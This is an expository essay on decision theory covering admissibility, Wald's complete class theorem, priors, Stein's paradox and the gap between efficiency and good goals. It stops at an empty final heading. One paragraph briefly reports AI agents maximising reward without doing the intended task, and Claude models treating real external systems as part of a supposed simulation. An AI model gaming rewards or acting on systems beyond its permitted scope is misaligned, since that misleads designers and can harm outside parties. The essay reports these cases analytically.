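# Complete class theorems and Dutch book arguments as constraints on form, not content

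## States, losses, priors and what it means for a decision rule to be efficient

Decision theory is the study of choice by agents (people, firms, machines) that do not know all the facts that affect the results of their choices. Two families of results concern agents that avoid waste. Complete class theorems go back to the 1940s, when the statistician Abraham Wald showed, in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, that under mild conditions an agent gives nothing up by keeping to plans that minimise expected loss under some assignment of probabilities. Dutch book arguments, which descend from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's account of the laws of probability as laws of consistency, show that an agent whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

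Both results appeal strongly to people who think about rational agents, because probabilities and expected values seem to follow from the minimal requirement that an agent not throw anything away. But neither result mentions any particular belief or goal, so it remains an open question how much an agent's efficiency reveals about the quality of its beliefs and goals. Asking that question properly takes about ten technical terms, and one small example can illustrate all of them.

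### A controller and a machine

A controller has to decide whether to run a machine or stop it. The machine is either sound or faulty, and the controller cannot see which. Sound and faulty are the two *states*, the ways the world might be that affect the result of an action. Running and stopping are the two *actions*. A *loss* is a number for how bad an action is in a given state. (Economists more often speak of utility, which is loss with the sign reversed.) Running has a loss of 0 if the machine is sound and 10 if it is faulty. Stopping has a loss of 5 if the machine is sound, because output is lost, and 0 if it is faulty. In the order (sound, faulty), the losses are (0, 10) for running and (5, 0) for stopping.

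Before it acts, the controller gets an *observation*. A sensor raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. A *decision rule* assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each possible observation. With two observations and two actions, there are four *pure rules*, which are rules that use no lotteries.

The *risk* of a rule is its average loss in a given state. The rule of stopping only on an alarm has a risk of 0.2 × 5 = 1 if the machine is sound, because the alarm goes off with probability 0.2 and the controller stops for no reason. If the machine is faulty, the risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2, because the sensor stays silent with probability 0.2 and the controller runs a broken machine. The opposite rule, running only on an alarm, has risks of 0.8 × 5 = 4 if the machine is sound and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it is faulty. The other two rules do not depend on the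 sensor, so the risk of each in a given state is the loss from the one action it prescribes.

| Rule | On silence | On an alarm | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | run | run | 0 | 10 |
| Always stop | stop | stop | 5 | 0 |
| Stop only on an alarm | run | stop | 1 | 2 |
| Run only on an alarm | stop | run | 4 | 8 |

This way of setting up a problem comes from Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which uses a factory lot instead of a machine. An inspector examines a sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot, and the loss from accepting a bad lot grows with the share of defective items above some threshold. Wald also adds the cost of observation to the risk. The machine example treats the controller's sensor as free to keep the arithmetic short.

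### Dominance and admissibility

In the last two rows of the table, stopping only on an alarm has a lower risk than running only on an alarm, whether the machine is sound or faulty. One rule *dominates* another when it has no greater risk in any state and less risk in at least one. (Wald's phrase was "uniformly better".) A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it. In these theorems, an efficient rule is an admissible one.

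Running only on an alarm is the only inefficient rule of the four. Always running has the lowest possible risk if the machine is sound, and always stopping has the lowest possible risk if it is faulty, so no rule can dominate either of them. Stopping only on an alarm does worse than always running in the sound state and worse than always stopping in the faulty state, but neither of those rules matches it in both. Lotteries do not dominate it either. For example, a controller that ignores the sensor and stops with probability 0.2 has the same risk of 1 in the sound state but a higher risk, 8, in the faulty one.

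With only four rules, a glance at the table is enough, but larger problems are harder. *Elementary Decision Theory* (Chernoff and Moses, 1959) describes a visitor to a rainy town who reads a weather indicator (fair, dubious or foul) and then picks one of three outfits, which makes 27 pure rules. One of these, the "contrary man's strategy", puts the visitor in boots and raincoat when the indicator reads fair and in light clothes when it reads foul. Like running only on an alarm, it responds to the signal backwards, and another rule dominates it. But a plan that looks reasonable, wearing full rain gear if the indicator reads foul and light clothes otherwise, is also dominated. It has average losses of 0.45 on dry days and 3.5 on wet ones. Wearing a plain raincoat on both dubious and foul readings, and light clothes only on fair ones, lowers these to 0.40 and 3.4. Few people would see this without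 doing the sums. Chernoff and Moses keep eight of the 27 rules.

Admissibility, as the university notes *Decision Theory 1* (2025) define it, also depends on the family of candidate rules and on the loss function. Suppose the controller could choose only among always running, always stopping and running only on an alarm, without the option of stopping only on an alarm. Neither of the first two rules dominates the third, so the third would be admissible. It would become inadmissible again if we also allowed lotteries, because running with probability 0.2 regardless of the sensor has risks (4, 2), while running only on an alarm has (4, 8).

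Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that an admissible rule need not dominate a given inadmissible one. For example, running only on an alarm is inadmissible and always running is admissible, but a controller that switched to always running would raise its risk in the faulty state from 8 to 10. Knowing that a rule is inadmissible is therefore a reason to look for a rule that dominates it, not to adopt just any admissible rule. Rougier also assumes that the rules being compared take about the same effort to compute, and Wald claims only that it is reasonable to judge a rule solely by its risk.

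### Priors and Bayes-optimal rules

Dominance eliminates only one of the four rules. The controller's choice among the other three should depend on the probability of a fault, which the table doesn't give. A *prior* is an assignment of probabilities to the states before any observation. A rule's expected loss is the sum of its risks in the two states, each weighted by the prior probability of that state. The rule with the least expected loss is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior and that loss.

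If the prior probability of a fault is 0.3, the expected loss is 3 for always running the machine, 3.5 for always stopping it, 1.3 for stopping only on an alarm, and 5.2 for running only on an alarm. The Bayes-optimal rule is therefore to stop only on an alarm. If the prior probability is 0.05, the four losses become 0.5, 4.75, 1.05 and 4.2, and the Bayes-optimal rule is to run the machine always, even when the alarm sounds.

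If the prior probability that the machine is faulty is 0.05, it is better to keep running it even after an alarm. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, raises the probability of a fault to about 0.17, at which running has an expected loss of 1.7 and stopping 4.1. With a prior of 0.3, the same alarm raises the probability to 0.63, and stopping is much better, with an expected loss of 1.8 against 6.3 for running. Rougier proves that, for any finite set of actions, choosing the action with the least expected loss after each possible observation gives a rule with the least expected loss of all rules, so deciding one observation at a time agrees with comparing whole rules in advance.

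The definition of Bayes-optimality is the same whether the prior is well founded or foolish. The prior may be a known frequency, as when an electrician knows what share of households in a town use a lot of current, or it may be a degree of belief based on little evidence. Wald wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where it does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He included Bayes-optimal rules in his book mainly because he needed them for his theorems.

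### Form and content

Deductive logic is a useful comparison. If someone reasons that all metals are magnetic and copper is a metal, so copper is magnetic, they have made no logical mistake. A logician can object if someone accepts both premises and denies the conclusion, because those three attitudes are inconsistent. But logic alone can't determine which of the three to give up, and finding out whether copper is magnetic requires testing it with a magnet.

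A *constraint on form* restricts how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices fit together, whatever they are about, while a *constraint on content* restricts which particular beliefs or goals the agent has. For example, a rule against accepting the premises of a valid argument and denying its conclusion is a constraint on form, and a rule against believing that copper is magnetic is a constraint on content.

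Dominance depends on content as well as form. Running only on an alarm is a bad rule because it fits badly with the controller's losses and its view of the sensor. The argument against the rule takes both as given, and changing either can reverse the verdict. Wald treats the loss function as a "datum of the problem", and Rougier accepts the statistical model as true, as a working hypothesis, before any analysis starts.

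Suppose the sensor is wired backwards, so that the alarm goes off with probability 0.2 when the machine is faulty and 0.8 when it is sound. This swaps the risks of the two rules that use the sensor. Running only on an alarm now has risks (1, 2), and stopping only on an alarm has risks (4, 8). If a controller assumes the wiring is correct and stops only on an alarm, its rule is efficient under the probabilities it assumes. With the actual probabilities, the rule is the only dominated one of the four, and checking the controller's choices against its own assumptions would not reveal this.

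Losses can do the same, as an example from Chernoff and Moses shows. An electrical contractor wires houses for families whose peak use is 15, 20 or 30 amperes, and asks each family about its use beforehand. Thick wire costs more, while wire that is too thin means a second visit and a damaged reputation. For this contractor, putting 15-amp wire in every house has average losses of 1, 5 and 7 for the three types of family. A rule that takes the family's answer into account has average losses of 1, 3.5 and 4, and so dominates it. An exercise at the end of the chapter replaces the contractor with a "fly-by-night operator", who loses 1, 2 or 3 depending on the thickness of the wire, whichever type of family lives in the house. For the operator, 15-amp wire everywhere has a risk of 1 in every state and dominates every other rule. The fuses burn out exactly as often as before, since only the losses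 have changed. A contractor accused of waste could therefore answer the charge either by wiring the houses better or by no longer caring whether the wiring is adequate.

The examples suggest that we can't infer from an agent's wasting nothing that its beliefs are true or its goals are good, or even that they are more likely to be. But the examples cover a single decision, with the losses and the prior fixed in advance. When an agent learns, competes with others or goes through long training, the processes that remove its waste could conceivably also improve its beliefs or push its goals in some direction. That possibility is harder to rule out with a two-by-two table.

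The question matters for AI systems because developers train them to pursue objectives efficiently, and the objective or the system's picture of the world may be wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that maximised the reward they were given but did not do the task their designers intended. In July 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had mistakenly told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models treated real outside systems as part of the exercise.

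## From undominated to Bayes-optimal: the complete class theorem

Three of the controller's four rules are admissible, and each is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The fourth, running only on an alarm, is dominated and is not Bayes-optimal for any prior. Wald proved that this pattern holds in every problem with finitely many states and actions, with some qualifications about states of zero probability.

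In the 1947 paper, Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, there is a Bayes-optimal rule whose risk is no greater in any state. In the 1950 book, Wald strengthened "no greater" to dominance. A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. The complete class theorem is that the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class when there are finitely many states and actions. Wald also noted that if a smallest complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules.

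### From risks to a prior in four steps

With finitely many states, the proof is geometric, and with two states it can be drawn in two dimensions. We remove the sensor for now and give the controller a third action, running the machine at half speed, which has a loss of 3 if the machine is sound and 6 if it is faulty. Without observations, each action is a decision rule, and its risk in each state is its loss in that state.

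We can plot each action as a point (x, y), where x is its risk if the machine is sound and y is its risk if the machine is faulty. Running is (0, 10), stopping is (5, 0) and half speed is (3, 6). Lower and further left is better. Half speed looks like a reasonable compromise. It has lower risk than running if the machine is faulty and lower risk than stopping if it is sound, so neither of those actions dominates it.

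A controller can also choose by lottery. Tossing a fair coin between running and stopping gives risks of (2.5, 5), which are lower than those of half speed in both states. Stopping with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and running otherwise, also dominates half speed. Varying the coin's bias lets the controller reach every point on the segment between (0, 10) and (5, 0), and lotteries that include half speed fill in the rest of the triangle. The set of achievable risks is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

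If an option is admissible, no achievable point improves on it. The fair coin is one such option, and the points that would improve on it fill the region below and to the left of (2.5, 5). The achievable points and these improvements are therefore two convex sets with no point in common, so the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between them. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.) Here the boundary is the line 2x + y = 10. Running, stopping and every lottery between them lie on it. Half speed lies above it, because 2 × 3 + 6 = 12, and all the improvements on the coin lie below it.

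The coefficients (2, 1) form the line's normal vector, which is perpendicular to the line. Dividing them by their sum gives (2/3, 1/3), which is a prior because both numbers are positive and they add up to 1. If the machine is sound with probability 2/3, an option's expected loss is (2x + y)/3. Every point on the line has an expected loss of 10/3, and no achievable option has a lower one. Half speed has an expected loss of 4. It isn't optimal under any other prior either, because it is better than running only if the probability of a sound machine is below 4/7, and better than stopping only if that probability is above 3/4.

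The argument is the same for any finite number of states, with one coordinate for each, but it must also rule out negative weights, since probabilities can't be negative. If the normal vector had a negative coordinate for some state, we could keep lowering a point's risk in that state. The point would stay inside the region of improvements while its weighted sum rose without limit, so it would eventually cross the boundary, which is impossible. So no weight is negative. The admissible rule must lie on the boundary because it is achievable and there are improvements arbitrarily close to it. This means no achievable rule has a smaller weighted sum, so the admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for the prior that the weights define.

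This shows that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. For the Bayes-optimal rules to form a complete class, every rule outside the class must also have a Bayes-optimal rule that dominates it, and in some problems the improvements never end. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example with a single state, in which an action is any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is the number chosen. Halving the number always reduces the loss, so no action is admissible.

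When the numbers of actions and observations are finite, the set of achievable risks includes its edges and the search does end. Wald found the dominating rule by subtracting the risks of the rejected rule from those of every other rule, then picking the rule whose largest remaining risk is smallest (a *minimax* rule). After the subtraction, the rejected rule has risk 0 in every state, so the minimax rule's risk can't be above 0 in any state. For half speed, the procedure selects a lottery that stops with probability 7/15. Its risks are about (2.33, 5.33), two thirds of a unit lower in both states. These risks also lie on the line 2x + y = 10, so the lottery is Bayes-optimal for the prior (2/3, 1/3). Wald proved separately that minimax rules are Bayes-optimal in general.

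### The priors behind the controller's rules

With the sensor restored and the half-speed option removed, the controller's four rules are the corners of a parallelogram: (0, 10), (5, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 8). The two lower-left edges meet at (1, 2), the rule of stopping only on an alarm. The edge from (1, 2) to always running, at (0, 10), lies on the line 8x + y = 10. Normalising the coefficients (8, 1) gives a probability of 8/9 that the machine is sound. The edge from (1, 2) to always stopping, at (5, 0), lies on x + 2y = 5, which gives a probability of 1/3.

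If the prior probability of a sound machine is below 1/3, the controller should always stop. Between 1/3 and 8/9 it should obey the alarm, and above 8/9 it should always run. At exactly 1/3 or 8/9, two of the rules tie, and so do all the lotteries between them.

The theorem therefore usually gives a range of priors. For example, obeying the alarm is Bayes-optimal whether the controller assigns probability 0.4 or 0.85 to the machine being sound. Only a randomized rule narrows the range to a single prior. A controller that stops on an alarm and tosses a fair coin on silence has risks of (3, 1), and this rule is Bayes-optimal only under the prior that gives the sound state probability 1/3.

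Statisticians already knew part of this when Wald wrote. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had studied rules that decide between two hypotheses by checking whether the ratio of the data's probabilities under each is above some threshold. Obeying the alarm is such a rule, since an alarm is four times as probable from a faulty machine as from a sound one. Neyman and Pearson showed that these rules are admissible if the threshold is positive and finite. Wald described the complete class theorem as in a sense the converse, because it implies that any admissible rule for two hypotheses must have this form.

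### States with probability zero

The theorem has a companion that runs in the opposite direction, and the two don't quite match.

- If a rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every state a positive probability, the rule is admissible.
- If a rule is admissible, it is Bayes-optimal for some prior, but that prior may give some states a probability of zero.

To prove the companion result, suppose another rule dominated the Bayes-optimal one. It would have no greater risk in any state and less in at least one. Because that state has positive probability, the other rule would have a smaller expected loss, which contradicts the assumption that the Bayes-optimal rule has the least.

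The argument fails if some state has zero probability. Suppose the controller can also run the machine with the emergency brake disconnected, with losses of (0, 12). If the controller is certain that the machine is sound, this and ordinary running both have an expected loss of 0. Disconnecting the brake is then Bayes-optimal, even though ordinary running, with losses of (0, 10), dominates it.

Some admissible rules are Bayes-optimal only for a prior with a zero in it. Demski's (2018) post *Complete Class* originally stated that admissible rules are exactly those that are Bayes-optimal for a prior with no zeros, but a commenter produced a counterexample. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Always forecasting 0 is admissible, because no other forecast has a loss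 of 0 on tails. But if the forecaster's prior gives heads a probability h, the forecast with the least expected loss is h. Forecasting 0 is therefore Bayes-optimal only if h is 0.

The problem comes from the shape of the boundary. Moving the forecast from 0 to 0.01 raises the loss on tails by 0.0001 and lowers the loss on heads by 0.0199, or 199 times as much. Moving it to 0.001 gives a ratio of 1,999, and the ratio keeps growing as the step shrinks. So if the forecaster gives heads any positive weight, however small, some positive forecast is better than 0. Geometrically, the curve of achievable risks flattens out as it reaches the axis, and the only line separating the curve from the improvements runs along the axis.

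Demski conceded the point but suspected that the original claim might still be true with finitely many actions. It is true if the number of observations is also finite. Compared with always stopping the machine, at (5, 0), obeying the alarm lowers the risk in the sound state by 4 and raises it in the faulty state by 2, a ratio of 2. The ratio is 0.5 for always running and 0.125 for running only on an alarm. A lottery over these three rules can't have a ratio above 2. So always stopping is Bayes-optimal whenever a fault is at least twice as probable as a sound machine, and many such priors give both states positive probability. There is always a largest ratio of this kind when the list of rules to mix is finite.

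The general theorem is in a textbook by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restates it as follows. If there are finitely many states, and the available rules are lotteries over a finite set of rules, then every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability.

The condition on observations matters. Suppose the alarm were a dial with a continuous reading, normally distributed around 0 for a sound machine and around 1 for a faulty one. There would still be two states and two actions, but low enough readings would favour soundness by arbitrarily large factors, so a controller who gave a sound machine any positive probability would sometimes run it. Always stopping is still admissible, but it is now Bayes-optimal only for a controller who is certain of a fault.

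### Infinitely many states

Many ordinary problems have infinitely many states, and in these the admissible rules match the Bayes-optimal rules much less closely. Suppose an agent must estimate an unknown quantity under squared error from one measurement, whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. The obvious rule is to report the measurement. Its risk is 1 in every state, and it is admissible, but, as Duanmu and Roy point out, no prior makes it Bayes-optimal. A Bayesian pulls the measurement towards whatever seemed probable beforehand. If the prior is normal, centred on 0 with variance K, the best estimate is K/(K + 1) times the measurement. This fraction is 50% for K = 1 and 99% for K = 99, and it stays below 100% for every finite K.

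Wald dealt with this by considering sequences of priors. Under the normal prior, the expected loss from reporting the measurement exceeds the least possible by 1/(K + 1), which shrinks towards 0 as K grows. Wald called a rule Bayes "in the wide sense" if its excess expected loss approaches 0 along some sequence of priors, and proved that such rules form a complete class under quite general conditions. The same result for rules that are Bayes in the ordinary, strict sense requires much stronger conditions, including versions of *compactness*, which roughly prevents the states from extending to infinity. Duanmu and Roy note that the measurement problem doesn't meet the strong conditions in Wald's early work.

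Other statisticians changed the notion of a prior instead. An *improper prior* can spread its weight evenly over the whole number line. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but applying Bayes's theorem to it anyway gives the measurement as the best estimate. Both approaches let in some dominated rules. Charles Stein showed that when an agent estimates three or more such quantities at once, reporting the measurements is still a limit of Bayes-optimal rules, even though another rule dominates it.

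Duanmu and colleagues found an exact match by extending the number system to include *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, which mathematical logic makes rigorous. They prove that a rule is admissible if and only if some prior gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability and no ordinary rule has a smaller expected loss under that prior. The agent must be able to use lotteries and the risks must be finite, but the theorem needs no compactness or continuity.

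In the coin example, suppose heads has an infinitesimal probability ε. Forecasting 0 then has an expected loss of ε, and forecasting any positive real number p instead raises that loss by p(p − 2ε), which is greater than zero. Only an infinitesimal forecast would do better, and ordinary rules don't allow one. Always forecasting 0 is therefore optimal among ordinary rules under a prior that doesn't rule out heads.

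The result is also useful in proofs. Duanmu and colleagues used infinitesimal priors to answer an open question about the Graybill–Deal estimator, a long-studied way of combining samples of unknown and possibly different accuracy. They proved that, for two samples, it is admissible within a particular class of unbiased estimators.

### What goes in and what comes out

Deriving a prior from the theorem requires a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each observation in each state, and the losses. The agent must also be willing to randomise. The theorem supplies none of these, and the resulting prior depends on them.

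Take the losses. If both losses in the faulty state double, every comparison of risks within a state comes out as before, so the same rules are admissible. But the range of priors for obeying the alarm moves from between 1/3 and 8/9 to between 1/2 and 16/17. Two controllers can follow the same rule while one of them thinks faults rarer and more costly than the other does. (Numerical losses also presuppose that the agent can compare any two outcomes, which some philosophers deny.)

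Half speed shows why willingness to randomise matters. If a controller can't or won't toss a coin, no available action dominates half speed, yet no prior accounts for choosing it. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) discusses a similar case, a variant of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each white or black, in an unknown mixture. A person can bet on white from the known urn or on either colour from the unknown urn, for the same prize.

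Someone who dislikes unknown odds may prefer the known urn, with its 49% chance of winning. No belief about the unknown urn justifies this choice, because on any belief either white or black has at least a 50% chance there. As with half speed, neither bet on the unknown urn is better for every mixture of balls, but tossing a coin to choose between them is. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that the coin toss wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

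Sometimes randomness in the environment takes the place of a coin flip. Greinecker and Kuzmics consider investors who judge a trade by the least favourable of several probability estimates. Suppose an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and an investor's estimates of the probability of 1 range from 1/4 to 3/4. This investor won't trade at any known price between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas a risk-neutral investor with a single estimate would be willing to stay out at only one price.

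Now suppose the investor has to place an order before learning the price, specifying what to do at each possible price, and that the price carries no information about the asset's final value. An order to do nothing at prices between −0.5 and 0.5 does worse than an order to buy one unit below 0 and sell one unit above 0. If prices in that range are equally likely, the second order gains 0.25 on average from them, whether the asset turns out to be worth −1 or 1. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, in their market, any order that no single prior can justify is worse in every state than some other order that involves no randomizing.

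Demski defends the complete class theorem as a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than Dutch book and money-pump arguments, which depend on hypothetical exploiters. A critic using the theorem can help the agent instead of exploiting it, for example by giving the half-speed controller a coin and showing that tossing it lowers the risk in both states, by the controller's own losses. I find it hard to see how anyone could defend the controller's choice without rejecting the losses or the use of a coin.

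However, the theorem assumes some probabilities, in the sensor's error rates and in the lotteries, and a foundation for probability shouldn't do that. Demski removes the error rates by making the states more detailed. Instead of one state in which the machine is sound and the alarm rings with probability 0.2, there are two, one in which the alarm rings and one in which it is silent. A faulty machine also gets two states. Each state now fixes the observation, and the prior over the four states includes the controller's beliefs about the sensor. Dominance then rules out fewer policies. For example, running the machine only when the alarm rings becomes admissible, because it makes sense for a controller that believes the sensor is wired backwards.

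Lotteries are harder to remove, because the convex set depends on them. Demski proposes treating coin tosses as part of the state of the world too, and deriving the numerical losses from the agent's preferences within each state, but the post only sketches how this would work.

### Choosing as if from a prior

An agent can be described as a Bayesian without choosing like one. The proof starts with a rule the agent has already chosen, finds a hyperplane that touches the boundary at that rule's point, and derives the prior from the slope there. The agent may have chosen the rule in some other way.

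Minimax choosers are the clearest case. Imagine a controller that refuses to put any probability on a fault and simply wants the smallest worst-case risk. Its best rule is to stop on an alarm and, on silence, to stop with probability 1/6, which has a risk of 5/3 in both states. This point lies on the edge x + 2y = 5, so the rule is Bayes-optimal for a probability of 1/3 that the machine is sound. Wald's term for such a prior is "least favorable": it is the one under which even the best rule has the highest expected loss. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, draws the general conclusion. People who follow Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but they always choose as if they were maximising it, even when they use the minimax rule. (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that a person can't or won't express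 in probabilities.)

The 1/3 is not the controller's opinion of the machine. Suppose a rush order raises the loss from stopping a sound machine from 5 to 20. The minimax rule is then to run on silence and, on an alarm, to run with probability 1/6. Its risk is 10/3 in both states, and the only prior that makes it Bayes-optimal gives the sound state probability 2/3, twice the earlier value, although nobody has learned anything about the machine.

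If the controller has to make both decisions about the same machine, one at the ordinary loss and one at the rush loss, this inconsistency produces a dominated plan. Using the minimax rule separately for each decision gives total risks of (5, 5), while obeying the alarm both times gives (5, 4). So the as-if description applies to a whole plan, and an agent that picks an admissible rule for each decision separately can still have a dominated plan. A controller that applied the minimax rule to the two decisions together would avoid this, still without any opinion about how probable a fault is.

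A commenter on Demski's post made a related objection using bargaining. The theorem's geometry also works with people in place of states. If no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, the outcome maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, with the weights playing the role of the prior. Nash bargaining picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Suppose two people can share gains x and y anywhere along the line 2x + y = 10. The product is largest at (2.5, 5), and the weights that fit this outcome are 2/3 and 1/3. But with those weights every division on the line has the same weighted sum, including (5, 0), which leaves one person with nothing, so the weights don't explain why Nash bargaining picks (2.5, 5).

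The commenter concluded that the theorem shows how to rationalise an outcome after the fact, not how anyone arrived at it. He or she added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the bargaining analogy would lead to.

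## What admissibility excludes and what it leaves free

Given the losses and the sensor's error rates, admissibility is a demanding test. Running only when the alarm sounds has four times the expected loss of obeying the alarm under every prior, so a controller can reject that rule without knowing anything about how common faults are.

Admissibility can exclude a larger share of the rules in larger problems. Suppose a dial with ten positions replaces the alarm, and each position favours a fault more strongly than the one before. The controller can run or stop at each position, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure rules. By Neyman and Pearson's result, an admissible pure rule runs up to some position and stops beyond it. Only 11 rules have this form, including always running and always stopping. Each of the remaining 1,013 has some other rule or lottery that dominates it.

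### Stein's paradox

Admissibility can exclude even a rule that looks like common sense. Suppose a statistician estimates p unknown quantities instead of one, again from a single measurement of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared estimation errors. The usual rule is to report the measurements, and its risk is p whatever the true values are. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that this rule is admissible for one or two quantities and inadmissible for three or more.

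James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for a better rule. If S is the sum of the squared measurements, the rule is:

estimates = (1 − (p − 2)/S) × measurements

For example, if the three measurements are 1, 2 and 2, then S is 9, the factor is 8/9, and the estimates are about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78.

The quantities need not be related. In their lecture slides, Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019) list the height of a blade of grass and the speed of a car passing a speed camera among their examples. The James–Stein rule lets the car's speed affect the estimate for the grass, and the total risk still goes down. Efron and Morris (1977) applied the method to the batting averages of 18 baseball players, and emphasised that its expected advantage doesn't depend on the players' true abilities.

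Part of the explanation is that errors tend to make a list of measurements too long. Each measurement's square exceeds the square of the true value by 1 on average, so S exceeds the true sum of squares by p, and shrinking the measurements corrects for this. But the same excess exists with one or two quantities, so it can't explain why three is the critical number. For that we need the risk itself. If a rule multiplies the measurements by 1 − a/S, and there are at least three of them, its risk is

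p − [2a(p − 2) − a²] × (the average of 1/S).

Shrinking lowers the expected error through the term 2a(p − 2) and raises it through the term a². With three or more quantities, the reduction is larger than the increase when a is positive and small enough, and a = p − 2 makes the difference as large as possible. With two quantities, the first term is zero, so shrinking only raises the expected error.

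The size of the improvement depends on the true values. If ten quantities are all truly 0, the James–Stein rule has a risk of 2 instead of 10. If they are far from 0, S is large, and the rule does only slightly better than reporting the measurements. A rule that shrinks the measurements towards 100 instead would also dominate the usual one, with its large gains near 100. Choosing a useful point takes some knowledge of the quantities, which the theorem doesn't provide. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, warn that a statistician who lacks this knowledge and picks the point by looking at the data loses the guarantee, and will probably do worse than without shrinking.

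The result also depends on adding up the errors. If the true values are 10, 0 and 0, the James–Stein rule has risks of about 1.03, 0.98 and 0.98 for the three quantities. The total is below 3, but the first estimate is worse than the measurement alone. For someone who cares only about the first quantity, reporting its measurement is still admissible.

James and Stein pointed out that their own rule is also inadmissible. With three measurements of 0.5, S is 0.75 and the factor is −1/3, so the rule turns positive measurements into negative estimates. Replacing negative factors with 0 lowers the risk. Rougier suggests calling the original discovery "Stein's bombshell", but adds that maximum likelihood, which in this problem means reporting the measurements, is still the dominant method in large areas of applied statistics.

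### Rules that ignore the evidence

Useless rules can be admissible. The rule "always run the machine" ignores the sensor, but no other rule dominates it, because no other rule has zero risk when the machine is sound. This holds however badly the rule performs when the machine is faulty.

A better sensor hardly changes this. If its error rate falls from 0.2 to 0.01, obeying the alarm has risks of only (0.05, 0.1), while always running still has (0, 10). Always running remains admissible, but it is now Bayes-optimal only if the controller's prior probability that the machine is sound is at least 198/199, up from 8/9. Always running becomes inadmissible only if the sensor never gives a false alarm, because obeying the alarm would then also have zero risk when the machine is sound.

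A rule that estimates an unknown quantity as 3, whatever the measurement, is admissible. (Samworth, in *Stein's Paradox*, uses 37, but any number will do.) If the true value is 3, this rule has zero risk. Another rule could match that only by also estimating 3 for every measurement, because normally distributed error can produce any measurement. But if the true value is 100, the rule's loss is 97² = 9,409, while reporting the measurement itself has an average loss of 1.

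With three quantities, always answering 3, 3 and 3 is still admissible, but reporting the measurements is not. Almost anyone who needed the estimates would still prefer the measurements. The constant rule does better only when the true values are close to 3, so it doesn't dominate reporting the measurements.

A rule is admissible if it alone has the lowest risk in some state, however improbable that state is and however badly the rule does in the others. If it only ties for the lowest risk, another rule may dominate it by matching it there and doing better elsewhere. In *Lecture Notes*, Hult observes that the admissible rules for choosing between two statistical models include always picking the first and always picking the second. He remarks that neither seems very desirable.

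### Reversing the loss

So far the controller has aimed to avoid damage and lost output. If we reverse the sign of every loss, it aims to cause damage and lost output instead. Running then has losses of (0, −10) and stopping has losses of (−5, 0). The risks become (−1, −2) for stopping only on an alarm and (−4, −8) for running only on an alarm. Lower risk is still better, so running only on an alarm now dominates stopping only on an alarm.

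At even odds, the expected losses are −5 for always running, −2.5 for always stopping, −1.5 for stopping only on an alarm and −6 for running only on an alarm. Running only on an alarm, which was not Bayes-optimal under any prior for the original controller, is now Bayes-optimal. It stays so for any probability of a sound machine between 1/3 and 8/9, the same range in which the original controller should stop only on an alarm. A saboteur and a careful operator with the same beliefs find the sensor equally useful but respond to it in opposite ways.

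Some rules are still indefensible. With the ten-position dial, the saboteur's admissible rules stop up to some position and run beyond it. There are 11 of these. The careful operator also has 11, and the two lists share always running and always stopping, so 20 pure rules are admissible for at least one controller. The other 1,004 switch between running and stopping more than once as the dial rises. No prior, and no loss that depends only on the action and the machine's state, can make such a rule admissible unless the controller is completely indifferent between running and stopping.

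An observer who knew nothing about the controller's beliefs or aims could therefore still tell when it was wasting information. For example, a controller that runs at low and high readings but stops at middle ones uses the dial poorly, whether its aim is to protect the machine or wreck it. The observer couldn't tell from admissibility which of those aims it has.

### How a belief can stand in for a loss

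To choose an action after an observation, a Bayesian controller computes the following for each action, and picks the action with the smallest total:

sum over states of (prior probability) × (probability of the observation in that state) × (loss)

The prior and the loss enter the expected loss only as a product. If we multiply every loss in one state by a positive number k and divide that state's prior probability by k, the product stays the same. The probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so we then divide them all by their sum. This multiplies every expected loss by the same positive number, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The same is true after every observation and for lotteries, so the controller makes the same choices as before.

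Each state can have its own k, so we can turn any prior without zeros into any other by adjusting the losses to match. A controller that obeys the alarm, gives a fault even odds and assigns a loss of 10 to running a faulty machine chooses exactly like one that is 99.9% sure the machine is sound but sets that loss at 9,990. At the limit, a controller that is certain there is no fault and one that thinks a fault quite likely but doesn't care what happens to a faulty machine are both content to run the machine always.

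### A mis-entered loss

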